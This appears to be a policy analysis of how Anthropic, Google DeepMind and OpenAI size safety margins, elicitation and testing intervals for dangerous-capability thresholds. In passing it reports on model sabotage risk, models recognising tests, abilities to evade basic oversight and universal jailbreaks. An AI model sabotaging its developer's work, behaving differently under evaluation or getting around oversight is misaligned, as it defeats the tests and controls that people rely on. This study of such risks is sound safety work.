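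Anthropic chose this cautious test to implement its safety buffer, but did not show that the buffer was sixfold. To do so, it would have had to test models of several sizes, plot their pass rates against effective compute, and estimate how much more effective compute separated the alert from the dangerous level.

The policy also included steps for handling mistakes. If a test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one before training resumed. If a model had passed the next threshold during training, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic found that it had under-elicited a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the safety buffer, it would not have to withdraw the model completely in most cases. The same small remainder of the buffer therefore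 had to cover training during tests, unknown techniques and testers' errors.

### The October 2024 revision

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. It would first run a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. A comprehensive assessment would follow if effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months of better fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these methods in calendar time because it could not reliably convert them into compute.

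Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In a review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions.

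A longer interval could make the margin safer if the extra time reduced the elicitation shortfall by more than users' techniques improved in the meantime. But those improvements compound, so a factor of 1.25 each quarter would become 1.56 after six months, more than the old 1.5-fold remainder.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing was too immature for it to predict precisely the size of the buffer it needed. It also removed the 1% limit on elicitation costs. Testers now had to match the effort of realistic attackers, including their scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They had to use models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full assessment.

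Under version 2.0, a model could keep its existing safeguards if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. It explicitly left room for later gains because customers might modify a model through its fine-tuning products, or thieves might improve a stolen copy. It did not put a number on this allowance, which excluded unexpected breakthroughs.

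Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic's elicitation as too weak. An Anthropic employee replied that under-elicitation had been significant but that the models were still far from the thresholds. In its published review, Anthropic had judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

The staff member's reply is reasonable only while the distance is large. Suppose testers miss techniques worth a tenfold increase in effective compute. If they estimate that the threshold is a hundredfold away, it is actually tenfold away, and the developer still has time to prepare. If they estimate that it is sixfold away, the model has already crossed it. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration, effective compute takes about 25 months to grow a hundredfold and less than 13 to grow tenfold, so in the first case the developer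 would have about a year less warning than the tests indicated.

The reply is also partly circular if the under-elicited tests are the basis for estimating that the model is far from the threshold. Other evidence could support that estimate, such as the model failing at steps much easier than the dangerous task. But a developer cannot keep relying on this distance as models improve, and Anthropic soon could no longer do so.

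### Claude Opus 4

Version 2.1, from March 2025, distinguished two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The version also split the threshold for AI research into two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

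Under version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, add the stronger safeguards, and check that the model did not need the next level as well. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. It had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Part of the evidence was the participant trial that found a 2.5-fold uplift. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against dangerous requests and better protection for the model's weights.

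Under this rule, the safety margin grows with the uncertainty of the tests. If tests could locate a model's ability only to within a factor of three in effective compute, Anthropic would have to add safeguards once its best estimate reached a third of the threshold. More accurate tests would let it wait longer, which gives the company a reason to improve them. The rule fails if weak elicitation makes testers confident in an estimate that is too low, because they would then see no need for a margin.

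Version 2.2 also relaxed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied it, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a hostile state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people gaining unrestricted use of a model. It said this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards in general) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is plausible for this particular threat. But the change also shows that protection depends on the safeguards as well as the size of the margin, since a company can alter the safeguards that crossing the threshold triggers.

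Anthropic handled similar doubts about AI research differently. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Unlike with Opus 4, it did not formally treat the model as having crossed a threshold. Instead, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which addressed much of the danger the threshold was meant to identify.

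### Risk Reports replace fixed test intervals

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 and its revisions changed both the procedure and the thresholds:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals, and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and confirmed that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it |
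| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and let a Risk Report stop its coverage up to 30 days before publication |

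Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. Under that version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. The report describes the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

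Just before a new report appears, the previous one can be seven months out of date. In that time, effective compute would rise about 3.6-fold at ninefold yearly growth, or 13-fold at double that pace, which is more than twice the old buffer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also objects to the delay in the August 2026 report, which covered events only up to 15 July, though the same delay would have seemed fine to him a year earlier.

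Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing separate analyses between reports, which it must do when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish within 30 days. Under these rules, important changes are analysed sooner than they would be in scheduled reports, but only if Anthropic recognises that a change is significant. A fourfold compute trigger also required measurement but left less room for interpretation.

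The main text of version 3.4 contains no numerical buffer. For the known-weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic asks for arguments because it found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its case on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats. Among the limitations, it acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

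Sudden changes in models' abilities matter for the decision to drop the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic thought that relying on rough predictions posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. If abilities can now jump, developers need such predictions more, even though they are harder to make.

### Test conditions and margins for the latest models

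Version 3.4 does not specify which tools, documents or web access a model must have during a test, so testers choose the conditions for each test. For Claude Mythos Preview, they gave the model web search and code execution on Humanity's Last Exam, and had it work as an agent in a virology trial. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes an influence-campaign test that used a version of the model with reduced safety training. In other tests of the model as an agent, Anthropic removed the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

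This flexibility lets testers adopt a better scaffold as soon as one exists. It also makes results harder to compare over time, since either a better model or a better scaffold can raise a score.

Some of Anthropic's customers can use an unrestricted version of its model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. A test of Fable alone would underestimate what Mythos users can do.

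Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed the threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but judges that it has not crossed the threshold for novel ones. To cross that second threshold, a model must be able to replace scarce expert knowledge. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in these tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

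That conclusion partly depends on Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1, which it held "with some uncertainty". It also depends on whether users could correct the weaknesses. If a checklist or a supplied document would prevent a model's errors, its failures are less reassuring than if it cannot do the reasoning at all. GPT-5.1, for example, did better with long documents once testers had it list the requirements and check its draft.

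Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under its policy, it plans a similar measure for models that cross the novel-weapons threshold, extending ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. The company seems to be adding some of these safeguards before it considers the threshold crossed. In practice this gives it a margin for error, but outsiders can't measure how large it is.

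The system card also describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks in cybersecurity. This margin applies to the filters, not to the model's distance from a capability threshold. Anthropic accepts that the filters will block more legitimate requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This kind of margin matters more once a model has passed a capability threshold, because the company can no longer argue that the model is unable to help an attacker.

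Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points to a gap in the company's classifiers that went undetected for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even a capability test with the best tools could not have revealed the gap, because it was in a safeguard that the company added after the test.

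### Acceleration and the AI research threshold

Anthropic considers the AI research threshold crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely to follow.

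Tests of individual tasks are becoming less useful for this decision. The outside commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best tests have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Mowshowitz cites another test, which assesses whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Such a test can still show improvement, but it does not directly measure how much faster the company's research is going.

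In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review by METR, whose staff saw the unredacted report. They calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With the policy's example figures, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to 76-fold growth a year and a factor of two to 81-fold, and no existing measurement is likely to distinguish them reliably.

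On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

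A safety margin is supposed to let a developer act on a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened, and waiting for benchmark results could repeat that mistake. But METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen, because Anthropic had redacted them to avoid helping competitors. Zinner also notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected size and timing of the acceleration. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far ahead of the expected acceleration Anthropic acted.

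It is also unclear which obligations the forecast triggers. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic says its expected progress met the threshold, but has not said that any current model did. It could therefore argue that the requirement does not yet apply, although it has already let METR review the relevant part of its August report.

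Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold twice in the preceding months. The July revision excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress may not lead to. Each change of definition also changes the distance to the threshold, so a fair comparison of margins over time would have to use a single definition.

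### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer for scientific reasons and its unconditional promise to pause for competitive reasons. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It now commits to delaying a model that has passed the AI research threshold either when Anthropic clearly leads its competitors or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match.

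Critics see this as permission to continue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. The organisers, led by Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the latest risk assessment itself and, in a heading, accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about the threat from automated research.

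Anthropic never showed that its tests produced a sixfold buffer, so the old number was less reliable than it appeared. But because the rules were fixed, Anthropic could recognise and report that it had missed a deadline by three days and had not designed some tests around the buffer. A comparable breach of a duty to make a strong argument would be much harder to identify.

Case-by-case judgement can also delay a release. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model for six weeks because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of the model, and will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train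 their successors.

The delay gives researchers time to improve the safeguards, which a sixfold compute buffer could not have guaranteed. But Amodei said a further delay depends on the company being "not satisfied" with its progress by January. METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. If they could publish the standard the classifiers must meet and the test results, outsiders could judge whether the extra weeks had been enough.

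## Google DeepMind: alert thresholds that can be moved

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its models under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. The company can adjust the policy's alert thresholds when progress speeds up, but it can also reset a threshold after a model has reached it.

### How the alert works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or critical levels for short. To set one, the company works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. For misuse, the added harm is relative to a world without generative AI.

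Testers use early warning evaluations, built around specific attack scenarios, to measure how close a model is to a critical level. The alert threshold should trigger if the model, or a successor, might reach that level before the next full assessment. Specialists then estimate how far away the critical level is, and the company draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If a model reaches a critical level, the company can make it generally available only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, based partly on a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient).

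The alert threshold mainly allows for growth in capability between assessments. A second margin covers uncertainty in the tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards.

### What triggers a full assessment

The first version of the framework, from May 2024, called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At ninefold yearly growth, a sixfold increase takes nearly ten months. Anthropic's 2023 policy also used a factor of six, but as the size of its buffer rather than its testing interval. To cover a full interval of growth, Google DeepMind's alert would have had to trigger at least sixfold below the critical level in effective compute, even with perfect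 elicitation.

Google DeepMind dropped both intervals in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an archived copy, contains only an intention to test the most powerful models "regularly" and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

Under version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version of the same model gets one only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff look at the new version's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may run shortened early warning tests.

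The company can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. Restricted releases have become more important. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google at first withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Four weeks later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a model he described as Google's strongest. Under version 3.1, Carbon would automatically need its own full assessment only if it counted as a new model, and versions that owe most of their abilities to the same original training run count as a single model.

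Tying assessments to material changes avoids repeating expensive tests on nearly identical models, but it requires a judgment about what counts as material. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, relied on the February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro because the company saw no material increase in capability in the framework's domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for the July release, used the same reasoning. For both models, the company ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold.

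Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which consists of long software tasks, it scored 49%, compared with 12%. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model excelled at coding and working as an agent. AI research is one of the framework's domains, and gains this large seem a good reason to repeat that domain's tests, although high scores on these benchmarks do not prove that a model can speed up AI research as a whole.

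The next model in the series to get its own assessment across all domains was Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. Google DeepMind says it sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. A marginal gap would be too small for a threefold increase in compute unless the checks for material change reliably caught that increase.

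### Tools, computing time and the tracked levels

Google DeepMind tries to test each model with suitable scaffolds, enough computing time to work on its answers, and other aids. It matches these aids to each threat scenario and aims to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. The tests therefore capture some of the gains that users would later achieve, so the buffer does not have to cover them. But version 3.1 does not specify a token budget, a number of attempts, or whether the model should have web access or manuals, so two test teams could follow it faithfully and get very different scores.

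Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the abilities at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Of the two so far, one covers help with CBRN attacks and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to recognise and use details of its own situation. A model that reaches a tracked level gets a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to this lower level of harm.

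A tracked level is therefore a capability threshold, not an alert. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at the research organisation GovAI welcomes the tracked levels because they bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer also points out that the framework does not explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm, although this is the only difference between the two CBRN levels.

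### A worked case: Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives the results of an assessment under version 3.1. The model reached two alert thresholds but no critical level:

| Domain | Alert threshold | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Reached | Modest uplift over the web, with some experts getting usable information for every stage of an attack |
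| Cyberattacks | Reached | Below the critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | Not reached | Some influence on people's beliefs in one-to-one conversations |
| AI research | Not reached | Completed single coding tasks but could not link them into a whole project without human help |

The CBRN result came from red-teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from a model. In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, Google DeepMind divided each scenario into stages and wrote a short summary for each stage of what someone could find using only the internet. The experts then tried to get more than that from the model. This comparison takes fewer resources than a trial with a control group, but its accuracy depends on how well Google DeepMind searched the web. If a summary omits a useful page, the model's uplift looks larger than it is.

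Some of the experts testing Gemini 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information across the whole attack path in both scenarios. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly towards certain details. The need for steering matters because the critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask. The modest average is less reassuring, since one successful expert could write down the prompts for others to use.

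Google DeepMind also ruled out the lower, tracked level for CBRN "with reasonable confidence", because it judged that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical detail to complete the most important attack paths. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that experts got usable information for every stage, unless they got it only by steering the model or the two judgements rest on different scenarios. The result also suggests that the CBRN alert threshold is more than marginally below the critical level. If the tracked and critical levels measure the same ability, a model that triggers the alert without reaching the tracked level must be below both.

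The model card, which summarises a longer report, does not list the tools Gemini had in the CBRN and cyber tests or state whether it could search the web, so readers of the card cannot tell how many of the tools users are likely to have were available in the tests. The company warned that its manipulation tests might not show the model's full abilities. It also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a testing environment but could not get around the restrictions.

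Google DeepMind released the model with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. In both domains, the alert led to protection before the company thought the model had reached a critical level, as intended under the framework.

### Whose effort sets the limit

Google DeepMind treats elicitation differently for misuse and for AI research. For misuse, it accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. For AI research, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google, so it also uses its own progress as evidence. If its researchers, who have full access and a strong incentive to succeed, cannot make a model speed up their work much, others probably cannot either.

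Most recently, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from start to finish. Models had begun to automate some parts of that process, but people remained involved.

Observing real research has clear advantages over a benchmark. The work is varied and hard to memorise, and researchers keep improving their scaffolds because they benefit from the improvements. Few outsiders have numbers of chips and researchers comparable to Google's, and Google can adopt any good technique that outsiders publish.

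But researchers can put a lot of effort into their research without putting much into eliciting a particular model, and they may keep using a familiar workflow when a better one exists. On AI research tasks, METR, a small nonprofit, got more than twice the score that Anthropic's own testers got from the same model, so the group with the most resources does not always find the best setup. That comparison involved a benchmark at another company, and it does not show that METR could have accelerated Anthropic's research.

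Other frontier companies are also outsiders, and some may work as hard as Google on automating research. They have little need for Gemini because they have their own models, but a state that stole Gemini's weights could combine them with its own methods. Well-resourced actors are the most able to match Google's effort, and Google DeepMind noted in its Gemini 3 Pro report that most of its threat scenarios for AI research involve them.

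Another problem is that a model may now reach the first AI research level later. In the second version of the framework, a model reached that level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.1 keeps only "has been used" and gives no figure. A model that could double the pace of research in a workflow nobody has built yet would count under the old definition but not under the new one. Google DeepMind still runs early warning tests in this domain. Advance notice has to come from those tests, because slow progress at Google one month shows little about what the same model could do in a better workflow six months later.

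The distinction therefore works reasonably well for judging whether AI is already accelerating Google's research, but it does not show the most the model can do. The company's assumption about misuse is sound, because there are many users and they can share what they discover. But version 3.1 gives no method for turning the expected extra effort into a larger buffer.

### Moving the alert in both directions

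Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer seems adequate. Lowering a threshold would trigger the alert earlier and so enlarge the buffer. But when a model reaches an alert threshold and the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". This would normally mean raising it, because otherwise the next model would set off the same alert.

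Whether raising the threshold is safe depends on what the closer assessment found. In a hypothetical example, the critical level corresponds to a score of 70%, the alert threshold is 50%, and scores can rise by 15 points before the next assessment. A model scores 55%, and the company raises the alert threshold to 65%. Another model then scores 64%, which doesn't trigger an alert, and could reach 79% before the next assessment. If the company raised the threshold only because the first model was not yet dangerous, it has cut the buffer from 20 points to 5. But if experts had found that the test was too easy and that the critical level corresponded to a score of 85%, the buffer would still be 20 points, and a model scoring 79% would be below the critical level.

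Google DeepMind's CBRN alert shows how difficult it is for outsiders to distinguish these two cases. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. In September 2025, the third version of the framework changed the definitions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company sharpened them to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures.

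Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised CBRN alert threshold, although it was not clearly weaker than Deep Think. It scored notably higher on questions about DNA cloning, and its score on troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly. Google DeepMind says the new method assesses expected real-world harm more directly, instead of mainly measuring ability. That is a legitimate reason to revise a threshold, particularly since the laboratory trial with novices had shown that written tests are poor predictors of practical success. But an outsider who saw only whether each model reached its threshold could wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen. Scoring both models against both thresholds would separate the change in the models from the change in the threshold.

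The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place even though Gemini 3 Pro had not triggered the alert, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold nine months later. So the revision did not leave the company without a warning or lead it to remove protection. The company was still free to remove it, and the GovAI reviewer criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Version 3.1 does not specify who can block a release or how the company resolves disagreements. It also drops the second version's explicit mention of putting release or further development on hold if available safeguards were insufficient, though a release still requires an internal decision that the risk is acceptable.

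Outsiders can object to a changed threshold only if they hear about it in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had released it without the safety report it had apparently promised governments.

The case for movable thresholds is that a fixed test stops being informative as models improve. Google DeepMind's cyber alert has stayed on from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set, so even a much stronger model could have solved only one more. It solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish, which showed that it still had clear limits, but 13 failures leave considerable uncertainty. If the challenges are a random sample of similar tasks, a model that can solve about 20% of such tasks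 would still fail all 13 about one time in twenty.

An alert threshold can still be useful after models have reached it. Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because Gemini models had already reached the cyber alert threshold. It otherwise relied on older results for these two models. If it had raised the threshold above Gemini 3 Pro's level, it might have skipped the extra tests.

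The company could therefore keep the old alert as a trigger for safeguards and extra testing, and add a second alert on harder tasks to measure the remaining distance to a critical level. The second version of the framework similarly suggested additional assessments for models that trigger an alert while still far from that level, to flag when stronger safeguards might be needed. Using two alerts would cost more than moving a single threshold, and the older one would trigger some unnecessary safeguards. When a test is plainly wrong, replacing it makes more sense, if the company publishes the old and new thresholds and the evidence for the change before applying the new one to a model awaiting release.

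## OpenAI: treating a model as over the line when tests cannot rule it out

OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when its tests can't rule that out. It did this with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. It does not keep a fixed margin between its test results and its thresholds.

### What the Preparedness Framework asks of a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards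 before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Tests should approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders could do the same. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, since scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It promises to include this uncertainty in its assessments but gives no formula.

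Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may skip the deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

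The first version of the framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute doubles in less than four months. The 2025 version instead ties tests to events, including the release of a frontier model, a large advance in an internal agent, and a significant change such as letting users fine-tune a model. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, which makes compute a poorer guide to when a test is due.

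The two versions also have different release rules. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the older rule, which let the company release only models it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The current framework lets OpenAI release a High or even a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### "Appropriate safety margins"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and follows the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI promises to include "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, but gives no size or unit for them. The only example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

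With a numerical margin, a developer acts when the score comes within a fixed distance of the capability threshold. OpenAI's rule is closer to asking whether the threshold lies within the range of plausible values for the model's true ability. If *m* is the best estimate of that ability, *σ* its uncertainty and *T* the capability threshold, the rule applies when

*m* + *kσ* ≥ *T*,

where *k* expresses how certain the company wants to be. The margin is then *kσ*. It shrinks as tests become more precise, much as it did under Anthropic's rule of 2025. OpenAI specifies neither *k* nor a method for estimating *σ*.

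The choice of *k* can determine whether testers rule out that a model has reached a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. Suppose a model scores 70%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The upper limit of its ability would be 79.7% at 95% confidence, which is low enough to rule out the threshold, but 83.8% at 99% confidence, which is not. This calculation covers only chance variation. *σ* should also include whatever the testers failed to elicit, which they can't calculate with a sampling formula.

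The rule is also weaker than a numerical margin when tests are precise. A model that scores just below the threshold would pass, although a small gain in capability after release could push it over the threshold. OpenAI's commitment to treat scores as lower bounds gives the Safety Advisory Group a reason to allow for that gain, but the group has to decide how much to allow.

The rule can use evidence that does not fit on a scale, such as an expert's report that a model solved a problem in an unexpected way. It also avoids false precision, which is a real danger since Anthropic never showed that its tests produced a sixfold buffer.

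A stricter definition of harm does not automatically produce a larger margin. The governance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the governance framework's upper two capability tiers for biology use almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

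### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and read a user's files, on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The scores alone did not require this decision. On ProtocolQA, a test of correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median expert's 42%. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, it scored below 80%, the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Seven biosecurity specialists who spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience.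 They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

OpenAI based its decision on the combined effect of small gains. In February 2025, it had already described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Each later improvement looked minor, but OpenAI reasoned that together they could take a model over the threshold. Looking at the total avoids judging each model only against the previous release.

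Web access accounted for part of the latest step. SecureBio found the agent about as good as OpenAI's o3 on tasks where consulting many sources helps little, but better on tasks that depend on it. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which probably exaggerated the difference.

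The framework required safeguards against misuse and stronger security before release. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitored all of its traffic with a two-stage filter, and prepared to ban people who tried to misuse it. Fortune (2025) quoted a defender of the decision who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit NTI, likewise called the classification a significant step.

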